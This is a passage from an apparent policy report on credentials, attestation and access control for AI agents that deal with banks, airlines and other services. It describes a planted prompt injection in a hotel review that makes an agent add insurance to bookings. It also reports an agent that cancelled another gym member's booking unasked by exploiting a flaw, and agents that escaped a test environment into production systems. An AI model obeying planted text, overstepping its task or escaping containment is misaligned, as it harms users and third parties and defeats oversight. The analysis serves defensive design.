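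### An agent whose prompt and memory change

Suppose the assistant runs the same weights, software and instructions that the laboratory tested. It passes attestation, then reads a hotel review in which an attacker has planted a command to add an expensive insurance policy to every booking. When the airline asks for a fresh attestation, every measurement still matches, because the attack changed only the conversation.

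Damodaran states that the protocol does not detect prompt injection, corrupted memory, or changes in behaviour after the agent summarises a long conversation. Damodaran calls a valid attestation of an agent that has drifted "a false signal of behavioral identity continuity". Asking for a new attestation before each payment helps against someone who replaces measured software between payments, but not against the planted review.

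One response is to measure the conversation too. Tsyrulnikov's receipt already includes a hash of the whole request to the model. A later version might hash the instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results separately, and link each receipt to the previous one. The airline could then check the instructions, which should stay the same, against a reference value. The other parts have no reference value because every honest conversation is different, so an unfamiliar hash there is no reason for suspicion.

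Memory that lasts between sessions is slightly easier to check. Example Travel could hash the assistant's memory when one session ends and again when the next begins. If the hashes differed, someone had edited the memory in between. But if the assistant saved the planted instruction as a useful note during a session, the hashes would match.

Records of the agent's actions are more useful here than measurements of the system itself. In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the agent's keys and logs every action it signs or refuses to sign. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes connecting such records to evidence from the hardware. After the hotel review, the log would show an insurance purchase that the traveller never requested.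 This would help the airline settle the dispute, but only after the assistant had bought the policy.

### What a hash of the weights leaves open

Even in a fresh session with no attacker, a matching hash of the weights does not guarantee matching behaviour, because the running model may differ from the hashed file. To save memory, software often *quantises* a model, storing its numbers with less precision, and this can happen after hashing. Tsyrulnikov notes that quantisation and other optimisations can change the model's calculations while the hash stays the same. If the laboratory tested M-3 at full precision and Example Travel runs it at reduced precision, its error rate may differ from the 9 in 200 that the laboratory measured.

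The hash also doesn't cover the settings for choosing words, such as the temperature. A future receipt could include them, but the airline could not confirm them by rerunning the model. Large models on GPUs do not reliably produce the same output twice, so a different answer would not prove that the settings were wrong. The instructions and tools need their own hashes.

As with an edited system card, a mismatched hash does not show how much has changed. Even knowing the size of the change would not reveal its effect, because a little extra training might improve the assistant's choice of fares or remove its habit of asking before it pays, so someone has to repeat the test whenever the hash changes.

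When the hash and the rest of the configuration match, the airline can use the laboratory's results as a guide to this assistant, but the uncertainty in those results remains. An assistant that chose the wrong fare in 9 of 200 test bookings may choose the wrong fare now, even if every measurement matches.

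## How resource providers can use credentials in access decisions

After a service has checked a credential and any attestation, it still has to use the results to decide how to answer a specific request. Suppose Example Travel's assistant asks a customer's bank to pay 20,000 euros for a group tour. The bank has never dealt with the assistant, and it may not be able to recover the money if the payment is wrong.

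### Attribute-based access control

Many older access control methods work only for visitors that a service already knows. An access control list needs an entry for each visitor. With role-based access control, an administrator gives each visitor a role, such as "manager", that comes with fixed permissions. *Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) instead uses rules about a visitor's characteristics, so a bank, for example, can write the rules before any particular agent requests access.

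*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method for NIST, the US standards agency. It defines an access decision as one that depends on attributes of the *subject* (the person or software making the request), attributes of the *object* (whatever the subject wants to use), *environment conditions* such as the time or the current threat level, and policies that refer to all of these. In the guide's example, a hospital lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another nurse, it records the nurse's job and department without changing the rule.

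The guide splits the work between several components. A *policy information point* collects the attributes, a *policy decision point* applies the rules to them, and a *policy enforcement point* carries out the decision. At the bank, the information point would fetch the assistant's credential, the issuer's revocation list and the attestation result. The enforcement point would sit in front of the payment system and allow or block the payment. The bank could then change its rules without changing the payment system.

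Hu and colleagues also describe *metaattributes*, which are facts about an attribute, such as who assigned it and when. They suggest combining these into a confidence score that reflects trust in the source, the age of the information and how often someone validates it. Such a score suits agents well, because the bank should trust the statement "wrong fare in 9 of 200 bookings" less if it comes from Example Travel than if it comes from an independent laboratory. But a combined score can hide a serious weakness, since a trusted laboratory's three-year-old test might score the same as an unknown laboratory's test from last week. The bank would do better to set separate conditions for the issuer and the date.

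The guide assumes a large organisation with some central authority over attributes. For example, one department may say "Job Lead" where another says "Task Lead", and the guide calls for someone to maintain a list of equivalent terms. No such authority exists for visiting agents. If two laboratories both report "payment accuracy", the bank has to find out whether they are referring to the same test. The guide also acknowledges that an ABAC system depends partly on whoever issues the attributes. If a laboratory passes bad agents, the bank's software will apply the rules correctly and still approve the wrong payments.

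### A policy for a bank's payment interface

The policy below uses four attributes from the assistant's credential and attestation: the model version, the issuer, the test date and the attestation status. The thresholds are invented.

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY
Apply the first rule that fits. Treat a revoked or expired
credential as missing.

1  REFUSE if a signature is invalid, or if the customer's
   mandate does not cover the request.

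2  PAY up to 20,000 euros if all of these hold:
     issuer          on the bank's list for payment tests
     test date       no more than 90 days ago
     attestation     valid, and no more than 5 minutes old
     model version   the same in credential and attestation

3  ASK THE CUSTOMER, up to 20,000 euros, if the issuer and
   test date pass but the agent has no attestation.

4  ASK THE CUSTOMER, up to 300 euros a day in total, if the
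   bank can identify the operator.

5  Otherwise, READ-ONLY access to the account balance.
```

The bank checks the mandate first because no test result can give an agent authority that the customer withheld. The rest of the policy gives these answers:

| Amount | What the assistant presents | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 euros | Listed laboratory, 40-day-old test, attestation with the same model version | 2 | Pay |
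| 20,000 euros | The same credential, no attestation | 3 | Ask the customer |
| 20,000 euros | The same credential, attestation with a different model version | 5 | Show the balance only |
| 20,000 euros | Example Travel's own test | 5 | Show the balance only |
| 250 euros | Example Travel's own test | 4 | Ask the customer |

The bank treats a mismatched attestation more strictly than a missing one. A mismatch is evidence that the laboratory tested a different system. Many honest operators have no attestation because they reach their model through a developer's API. An operator could exploit this by withholding an attestation that would show a mismatch, but its agent would then need the customer's approval for every payment.

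The 90-day limit is a compromise. An unchanged model can still fill in a payment form, so the result of an ability test can stay useful for as long as the version matches. But attackers keep finding new prompt injections, so a good result on an injection test loses value even if nobody changes the agent. A more careful policy would set a separate limit for each kind of test.

When the bank rejects a payment, it also has to decide how much to explain. Hu and colleagues recommend giving subjects a way to find out why a system denied them access and how to fix the problem, but they note that hiding some rules makes it harder to manipulate attributes. The bank can safely tell Example Travel that the test is too old, because the only remedy is a new test. It has more reason to withhold the patterns it uses to spot fraud.

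### Answers between yes and no

Most of the rules in this policy restrict access rather than fully granting or denying it. Each restriction limits a different kind of damage.

*Read-only access* stops an agent from changing anything, but not from passing on what it reads. As Wei and Xiong point out, a service that withdraws read access can't take back the information it has already released. The bank might therefore show an unknown agent the balance but not the list of past payments, which could reveal the customer's doctor or employer.

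*Rate limits* cap how many requests an agent can make in a given time. They slow down a malfunctioning agent and limit an attacker's attempts. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of getting past a defence, an agent limited to five attempts has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank has to count attempts per customer or per operator, because an operator could get around a per-instance limit by starting more instances.

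A signed capability token can include a spending cap, which directly limits financial loss. Prakash (2026) describes *AIP*, a protocol that uses such tokens, and reports that checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in one implementation, so providers don't need to skip the check to save time.

The bank has to keep a running total because a signed ceiling does not show how much the agent has already spent. The limit can still fail if requests arrive together. Suppose 300 euros remain and two agents each ask for 200 euros at once. If the bank's software reads the total for both requests before updating it, it approves both and the customer loses 400 euros. Wei and Xiong show that a shared limit holds if the software reserves the money in one indivisible step before approving a payment.

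*Human confirmation* lets the customer decide. The bank should ask through its own app, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe the payment. Each approval should cover only one payee and one amount. Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorization, but according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, the protocol doesn't specify what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

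Users pay less attention to confirmation requests the more often a service sends them. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) compares the problem to a log-in attack in which a thief sends so many approval requests that the victim eventually accepts one. An agent that asks too often can likewise train its user to click "allow" without reading. A credential that lets a service skip some confirmations could make the remaining ones more effective, since users are more likely to read an occasional request. *Back to the Future* also warns that an agent may use its ability to question the user to collect passwords.

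### What the evidence is worth on one payment

A credential's value depends on how much more often fit agents hold one than unfit agents do. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 agents ask a bank for a payment. Of these, 2% are unfit, meaning that they would send the money to the wrong place and the bank would lose the full amount. Fit agents cause no loss.

Every fit agent declares itself "tested for payments", and so do 90% of unfit agents. A third-party credential is harder to get, and 95% of fit agents hold one, compared with 10% of unfit agents.

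| The bank accepts | Fit agents | Unfit agents | Share unfit | Expected loss on 20,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 9,800 | 200 | 2% | 400 euros |
| Agents that make the claim | 9,800 | 180 | 1.8% | 361 euros |
| Agents with the credential | 9,310 | 20 | 0.21% | 43 euros |

In general, let *u* be the share of agents that are unfit, *a* the share of fit agents that have the evidence, and *b* the share of unfit agents that have it. The chance that an accepted agent is unfit is then

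*ub* / (*ub* + (1 − *u*)*a*)

For the credential, this is 0.02 × 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95), or about 0.21%. The claim saves the bank 39 euros per payment on average, while the credential saves 357. On a 300-euro payment, the credential would save only about 5 euros, which might not cover the cost of checking it and turning away good customers.

The result is sensitive to *b*. If unfit agents obtain credentials more easily and nothing else changes, the benefit shrinks quickly:

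| Unfit agents with a credential | Share unfit among holders | Expected loss on 20,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21% | 43 euros |
| 30% | 0.64% | 128 euros |
| 50% | 1.06% | 213 euros |
| 90% | 1.90% | 379 euros |
| 95% | 2% | 400 euros |

At 95%, fit and unfit agents are equally likely to hold the credential, so it provides no evidence of fitness. At 90%, it is slightly weaker evidence than the self-declared claim, because some fit agents lack it.

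Unfit agents could obtain credentials at such rates even if no laboratory lowers its standards. Suppose each laboratory passes 10% of unfit agents, and its errors are independent of the others'. If operators can try ten laboratories and show the bank only a pass, about 65% of unfit agents will end up with a credential. Nearly all fit agents will too, and the expected loss will rise to about 262 euros. Operators that replace a tested model with a worse one also raise *b*, because an unfit agent then presents a credential that a fit one earned. The bank's attestation rule addresses this kind of substitution.

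The share of unfit agents could change as well. If a bank becomes known for paying 20,000 euros on the basis of a credential, it will attract people who want to abuse this policy. If 10% of agents are unfit instead of 2%, the expected loss on a credentialed payment rises from 43 to 231 euros, even if the laboratories work as well as before.

Of the 670 agents without credentials, 490 are fit and 180, or about 27%, are unfit. That share is high enough to justify extra checks, but refusing all of these agents would mostly turn away fit ones. The 27% figure assumes that nearly every fit agent has a credential. If only 10% of fit agents and 1% of unfit agents had one, about 2.2% of the agents without a credential would be unfit, barely more than the 2% among all agents. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence that an agent is unfit while a scheme is new.

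### What services check in late 2026

Many services that agents use don't check credentials. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without authentication. The measurement team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Standards groups are still working on the basics. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme when the IETF met in San Francisco, and asks why anyone wants to identify them.

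#### Web Bot Auth

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which automated software identifies itself by signing its web requests instead of using a user-agent string, which is easily faked. A header in the request helps the website find the sender's public keys, which the operator publishes in a directory at a standard address. The website can then use the keys to verify who sent the request. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their draft has become an IETF working-group document, last updated on 1 September 2026, but is not yet a standard.

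A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish more information about themselves. The abstract of the May version lists identity, purpose, expected request rates and cryptographic keys. The June version takes its fields from OAuth's registry of client metadata, which Client ID Metadata Documents also use, and adds one object for Web Bot Auth. Purpose and request rate describe what an agent intends to do, and neither abstract mentions a model or test results. The draft would create a registry for new fields, so someone could propose a field that links to a system card.

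If the company behind the false homicide tip had signed its agent's traffic, the Philadelphia police could have used Web Bot Auth to identify the company, but not to learn how the model behaves.

#### AGNTCY's Agent Badge

AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, offers an *Agent Badge*, a Verifiable Credential that contains either an A2A Agent Card or a description in another format. A service that verifies the badge can confirm which organisation published the description and read the capabilities in it. But AGNTCY states that verification establishes only where the badge came from, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. In its sample badge, a company's issuer signs the agent's card unchanged, so the capabilities are still self-declared unless someone else has tested them.

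In AGNTCY, an administrator sets the access rules, which don't use those capabilities as evidence of competence. The administrator lists the tools that an agent may call, such as `gmail_find_email`, and marks each rule "Allow" or "Deny". Another setting, "Needs Approval", holds the call until a person responds on a registered device. The software applies the rules at the time of each call, so an administrator can withdraw permission without waiting for a token to expire.

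This works where a request specifies a tool, as in MCP. An A2A request has no field for the skill the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. A bank that received requests over A2A could not reliably tell from a message's structure whether an agent was asking for a balance or a transfer. AGNTCY suggests an extension that would let the sender declare the operation, provided that the declaration can only narrow what the sender may do.

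#### "Know Your Agent" in payments

Banks have long had to verify their customers under "Know Your Customer" rules, and payment companies now use the phrase "Know Your Agent" for a similar idea. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises a World Economic Forum article by the head of Socure, an identity company. That article lists four requirements: establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it may do, keep it accountable for its actions, and monitor its behaviour against approved limits. None requires testing the agent before admitting it, though the first could include identifying the model and the fourth could reveal bad behaviour after the agent has started work.

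*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital, describes early payment schemes as combining a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. These control what the agent may spend, regardless of its abilities. Both accounts come from outside the card networks, so they don't establish what any network's rules require, and a network could run tests that neither account mentions.

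| Scheme | Operator | Permission | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Signed request | Not part of the protocol | No test results in the published abstracts |
| AGNTCY's badge and access rules | Signed publisher | List of allowed tools | Self-declared, inside the badge |
| Know Your Agent, as PYMNTS describes it | Identity check | Check of the agent's authority | Monitoring after admission |

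The two schemes with public drafts or documentation, Web Bot Auth and AGNTCY, establish who is behind an agent, and AGNTCY also controls what the agent may do. Neither requires evidence of how well the agent performs, so a bank could not apply rule 2 of the example policy using only the information they provide.

### NIST's project on agent identity

An official standard could encourage services to ask for more information about agents. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security standards. They ask the public, "What metadata is essential for an AI agent's identity?" They also ask whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with the task, and whether an identity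 should be tied to particular hardware or software.

These questions could lead to a field for model versions or test results. However, the project concerns agents that a company runs on its own systems for office work, security and software development. An employer usually knows which model its agents run on and can test them itself. The bank in the example deals with "external agents from untrusted sources", which Booth and colleagues exclude from the initial effort, although they say later stages could cover public-facing agents.

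The Box Commons, one of the organisations that responded, wanted NIST to go further. Its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified information about how safely it behaves. It proposes a demonstration in which agents need a behavioural safety certificate before they can act in sensitive settings. Such a certificate is close to a capability credential, but it emphasises how an agent tends to behave more than what it can do.

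NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The notice still called the demonstration project "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the centre has released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and that it now accepts feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

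NIST's post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the comments, discusses shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under a user's own account, and too much reliance on human approval. It does not discuss tested ability. The post notes that consumer agents are harder to deal with than a company's own, because a business has little control over their identity and may be unable to tell them from people. Work on credentials that would link such agents to their users is at an early stage.

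### Limiting the action instead

The strongest objection to capability credentials starts from that difficulty. Some agents will show no evidence at all. An agent that works in the customer's own browser can send the bank the same cookies, account details and device signals as the customer, so the bank may not know that an agent is involved. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid log-in as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

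A service therefore needs protection that works without any information about the agent. Loosemore recommends safeguards for consequential actions: a spending cap, a new request for the customer's confirmation, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. These safeguards also apply to agents that identify themselves, and they work whether an agent is well behaved or hijacked. A bank that has them can reasonably ask what a capability credential would add. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice to organisations that use agents, urging them to limit agents' access, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down.

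The numerical example supports the objection. If the bank accepts every agent but caps the payment at 300 euros, the expected loss is 6 euros, compared with 43 euros for a credentialed agent that can spend 20,000. The cap also needs no laboratory, issuer list or attestation. However, a customer who owes 20,000 euros could not have an agent pay the bill in one payment. If the bank let the agent split that bill into 67 smaller payments, the expected loss would return to about 400 euros.

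The objection also exposes a weakness in the example policy. If the bank lets a logged-in customer pay 5,000 euros without confirmation but limits an unproven agent to 300 euros a day, the operator has an incentive to hide the agent behind the customer's log-in. To remove that incentive, the bank has to require confirmation of large payments in both channels and use credentials only to relax that requirement. Operators would then gain nothing by hiding a bad agent, and identifying a good one would mean fewer confirmations for the customer.

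Limits on single actions fail in some cases, though capability credentials do not always help. The simplest failure occurs when actions that are each allowed add up to more than the user wanted. In Wei and Xiong's example, the user wants one purchase, but two agents may each make one, so they make two. A limit on the whole task would prevent the second purchase, but evidence that both agents are competent would not.

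A large volume of requests can cause a related problem, even when each request is permitted. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Each objection was a permitted action. People were using the platform, rather than agents acting alone, but a more capable tool might have produced even more objections.

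A service can also overlook an action that needs a limit. Holistic AI (2026) describes an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel other members' reservations. Although nobody had told it to remove anyone, it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and nobody could undo the cancellation.

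The gym's first remedy is to repair its booking system, which would protect it from people as well as agents. But few services can find all their own flaws, and NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten password. AGNTCY mentions an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents found an unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A service that has reason to worry about undiscovered flaws would benefit from knowing how often an agent works around restrictions. However, tests measure this tendency less reliably if the model recognises that it is being tested.

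Credentials are most useful when an agent acts within its permissions but judges badly. *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible* (Liivak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a valid mandate but applies for a benefit its user is not entitled to. A cap on the number of applications would not prevent this mistake. The agency could check eligibility itself before accepting the form, which would be better than relying on the agent's test score. The agent's competence matters more when the service can't check the result. Loosemore is unsure whether the approach used in payments will carry over to benefits, health and housing.

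The telemedicine case is the clearest example. The entry "cannot process video" would have helped, and the portal could have relied on it even if it came from the agent's operator. A spending cap or an undo button would have made no difference, because the physician's agent only needed to read records. A general request for confirmation might not have helped either, since the physician had already overlooked the caveat in the diagnosis.

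## Privacy, exclusion and control over who issues credentials

A hospital portal or a bank that benefits from credentials might require them from every agent. Much of the burden would then fall on those with no say in the decision, such as users who want to keep their activity private, hobbyists who run their own models, and companies whose agents compete with the service's own.

### Linking one person's activity

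The privacy objection to such a requirement has four premises:

1. An agent shows several services the same identifier, or the same rare combination of facts about itself.
2. The services keep this information and compare it, or sell it to someone who does.
3. The combined record reveals something about the user that no single service knew.
4. The user cannot opt out without losing access.

Chan and colleagues compare this kind of tracking to cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a returning browser. They point out that even an ID without a name can expose someone, because the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. An agent that runs for months would reveal a lot about that person's preferences, and advertisers or political campaigns could use that information to influence what the agent buys or recommends.

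Flanagan raised similar concerns after the IETF's November 2026 meeting. A request to an agent can reveal far more about someone than a list of the airline websites they visited. For example, they might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved needs all of that information. But engineers are working on ways to pass a user's intentions and authority from one agent to the next, and Flanagan worries that someone could use the same data to reconstruct the user's circumstances.

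Participants in one session at the meeting discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. This matters for privacy because thousands of people may share the software's identifier, while an instance's identifier can be used to track one person.

Removing the identifier doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a million agents visit a group of websites. One in 20 runs a particular model version, one in 50 has a particular set of tools, one in 100 uses a particular version of its instructions, and one in 10 has a particular memory setting. If these features are independent, the expected number of agents with all four is

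1,000,000 / (20 × 50 × 100 × 10) = 1

In practice, the features in a record are correlated. All of Example Travel's customers use the same configuration, so its record only shows that a visitor is one of those customers. Someone who has fine-tuned a model at home is much easier to track, because the hash of their model file may be unique.

A central log-in provider can track users even if the services they use never share data. In OpenID Connect, for example, the provider learns which applications a person logs in to and when. A credential that the agent holds avoids this, because a service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. If the credential expires every few minutes, the issuer still learns from renewal requests when the agent is active, but not which services it uses.

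### What pairwise identifiers cost

The best reply to the tracking objection is to give each service a different identifier for the same agent. OpenID Connect already supports such *pairwise identifiers* for users. A provider could compute them for agents like this:

identifier = hash(secret, agent, service)

The airline and the hotel receive unrelated strings, and neither can work out the other's without the provider's secret. The agent needs a separate key and a separately signed credential for each service, because a repeated key or signature would identify it just as well as a repeated string. With selective disclosure, the agent can also withhold facts that a service doesn't need.

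Pairwise identifiers make it harder for services to notice a bad agent. Suppose a faulty agent makes one wrong payment at each of ten shops. With a shared identifier, the shops could pool their reports and see ten errors by one agent. With pairwise identifiers, each shop sees one error that might be bad luck, and a ban at one shop doesn't affect the other nine.

The provider could still connect the errors, but only if the shops report them and it acts on the reports. If the provider also operates the agent, it may prefer not to act. Chan and colleagues warn that an operator might ignore such reports, and that attackers or an overreaching government could obtain its database linking IDs to users. Pairwise identifiers therefore protect users from the services by concentrating information and responsibility in the provider.

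Showing fewer claims creates a similar problem. Suppose the travel assistant shows a bank only the claim that it "passed a payment test this year", and researchers later discover that M-3 mishandles refunds. The bank can't tell which of its past payments came from M-3. The issuer could keep a private record of which credential covered which model and help the bank after an incident, but the bank would then depend on the issuer's records and cooperation.

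These techniques also do little to protect users whose names the service needs anyway. An airline and a hotel can match a customer by name, even if the agent uses a different identifier with each. Pairwise identifiers are most useful for anonymous activities such as comparing fares, where services have the least need for a credential and can protect privacy most simply by not asking for one.

### Agents with no issuer to go to

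Suppose a service admits only agents with a credential from an accepted issuer, and the issuers charge for tests or deal only with companies. People who run open-weight models on their own computers would be unable to get a credential, as would many small developers and researchers. The service would turn their agents away for lack of a business relationship with an issuer, even though the agents may be as good as anyone else's. Chan and colleagues foresee that such users could be "locked out of services" or have to switch to a company that runs an agent for them.

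Chan and colleagues suggest modelling a solution on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated the certificates behind HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A website's software requests a certificate for its domain name. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string, which the software publishes on the site or in the domain's public records. Let's Encrypt checks that the string is there, then signs the certificate. The process is free and needs no human. Chan and colleagues propose that a similar service could work with popular software for running AI models, so that users could request IDs and attach them to their agents. They leave the practical details to future work.

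Free, automated issuance should work well for the identifier itself. An issuer's software can check that the agent controls its private key and then certify the matching public key. But if a service bans an agent, its owner can get a new key in seconds, so a clean record on a new identifier is weak evidence that the agent behaves well.

Certifying an agent's ability is much harder than certifying control of a website, which an applicant can show, for practical purposes, by publishing the issuer's random string there. An agent that answers 200 test questions correctly may have had help from a stronger model or a person. An automated issuer also can't keep its questions secret for long if anyone can apply, because applicants can collect them and publish the answers.

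Free tests also let an unfit agent keep trying until it passes by luck, much as an operator could try one laboratory after another. The issuer could limit each person to one attempt a month, but it would then have to identify them, which brings back the privacy problem.

A more workable version would separate testing from issuing credentials. A laboratory could test one popular configuration, such as an open-weight model with a standard harness and three fixed tools, and publish the score with the configuration's hashes. Anyone running that configuration could cite the result. A test that cost 5,000 euros would come to 10 cents per user if 50,000 people used the configuration.

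It is still difficult to show that a person is really running the tested model, since the owner of a laptop can usually fake the measurement. The free credential would therefore consist of a real test result and the user's word that it applies. This may be enough when the user bears most of the loss, as when a traveller secretly modifies the model and ends up with the wrong ticket. It is not enough for an agent that phones strangers, because other people would bear the harm if the user lied.

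Small developers would benefit less from shared tests because they use their own configurations, and every change may require another test. They would need cheap or subsidised testing. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS became the norm partly through pressure from browsers and search engines, and that browsers now warn users about sites without it. If services put similar pressure on agents before free credentials exist, people who run their own agents will be the first to lose access.

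Even if credentials are issued free, a platform may be able to exclude some of the researchers who study it. In a court brief, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, describes how journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that users volunteer. A platform that doesn't want this scrutiny can reject any issuer that would certify such a tool, if it chooses which issuers to accept.

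### Gatekeeping and Amazon's case against Perplexity

The same power could be used against competitors. The gatekeeping argument is that:

1. A few large developers, platforms or payment networks decide which issuers count.
2. Some of those companies also offer agents of their own.
3. They gain customers if rival agents can't get in.
4. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety requirement from an excuse to exclude a rival.

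The Knight Institute's brief comes from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

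Amazon and Perplexity explain their conflict differently. Writing on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Perplexity later argued that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

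Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, barring the assistant from its store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order later that month and overturned it on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. US computer-crime law penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is only a tool.

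The court also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as a finding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its computer-crime claims, which is not a final judgment. Amazon can still set terms of service. The court's reasoning might not protect Example Travel's assistant, which sends its requests from the company's own servers.

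On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in which it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law. The dispute was unresolved as of 21 September 2026 (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

That weekend, Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' log-in details. Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is as much a commercial concern as a safety one. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026)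 reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

The dispute supports the second and third premises, since Amazon has AI tools of its own and a commercial reason to keep others out. It also shows why an operator might refuse to identify its agent, because the label Amazon wanted would have made blocking easy. No issuer was involved, so the dispute is not an example of an issuer shutting out a rival. A better test score would not have helped either, because Amazon had refused Perplexity's AI products before Comet came out.

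Answering the gatekeeping objection therefore requires limits on what a service can do with a credential. The service could publish its conditions, accept any issuer that meets them, and hold its own agents to the same standard. Even equal standards can favour the company that writes them. Suppose a shop requires a 95% score on a test built from its own pages. Its own agent, trained on those pages, scores 97%, and a rival scores 93%. The rival would get 40 more orders wrong per thousand, which matters for non-refundable goods but much less for books that customers can return. If an independent body set the pass mark according to how much harm errors do, the shop would find it harder to use the test as an excuse to exclude rivals.

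Selective disclosure could also let an agent prove that it passed the test without revealing who built or operates it, so the shop couldn't reject it for belonging to a competitor. The issuer would hold the operator's contact details and release them after an incident. The shop might still recognise the agent from its network addresses or behaviour, and it would have to rely on the issuer in an emergency.

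Credentials would not oblige a shop to admit the agents that hold them. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Whether a large platform should have the same freedom as a restaurant is a question for contract and competition law. A refusal by a payment network would matter even more, because the agent could lose access to thousands of shops at once.

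### Where a requirement is most warranted

All three objections are weaker when fewer services require credentials. Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation" with IDs and argue against a universal requirement, partly because the wider effects are so uncertain. They worry, for example, that trusted agents could come to deal mainly with one another, leaving users little choice but to accept the privacy risks of an ID.

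They consider IDs most warranted where an agent can directly affect the world. Their two main examples are large financial transactions and contact with people. For big purchases or stock trades, an ID could help a service filter out unreliable agents and investigate losses. Contact through telephone services, online messaging or platforms for hiring online workers matters because an agent that can persuade people to act for it can do much more than its own tools allow.

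Even in these settings, they would admit agents without IDs, although a payment service could slow them down. They also suggest that a service could require an ID for large transactions. The two positions are compatible if the requirement applies only to those transactions. A telephone company, for example, could require an ID before an agent places calls but let any agent read its price list. The case for requiring capability credentials, which cost more to obtain than an ID, is narrower. A bank may need to know who is behind a large transfer, but it has less need for proof of the agent's competence if the customer confirms the payee and the amount.

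Slowing down agents without IDs can also exclude some of them in practice. A limit of 20 requests an hour would hardly affect a traveller's home-made assistant looking for one flight, but it would make a small company's price-comparison agent nearly useless, and that may be the agent an airline most wants to keep out. The airline could set the limit according to the load on its servers, apply it to its partners' agents as well, and keep the stricter checks for purchases.
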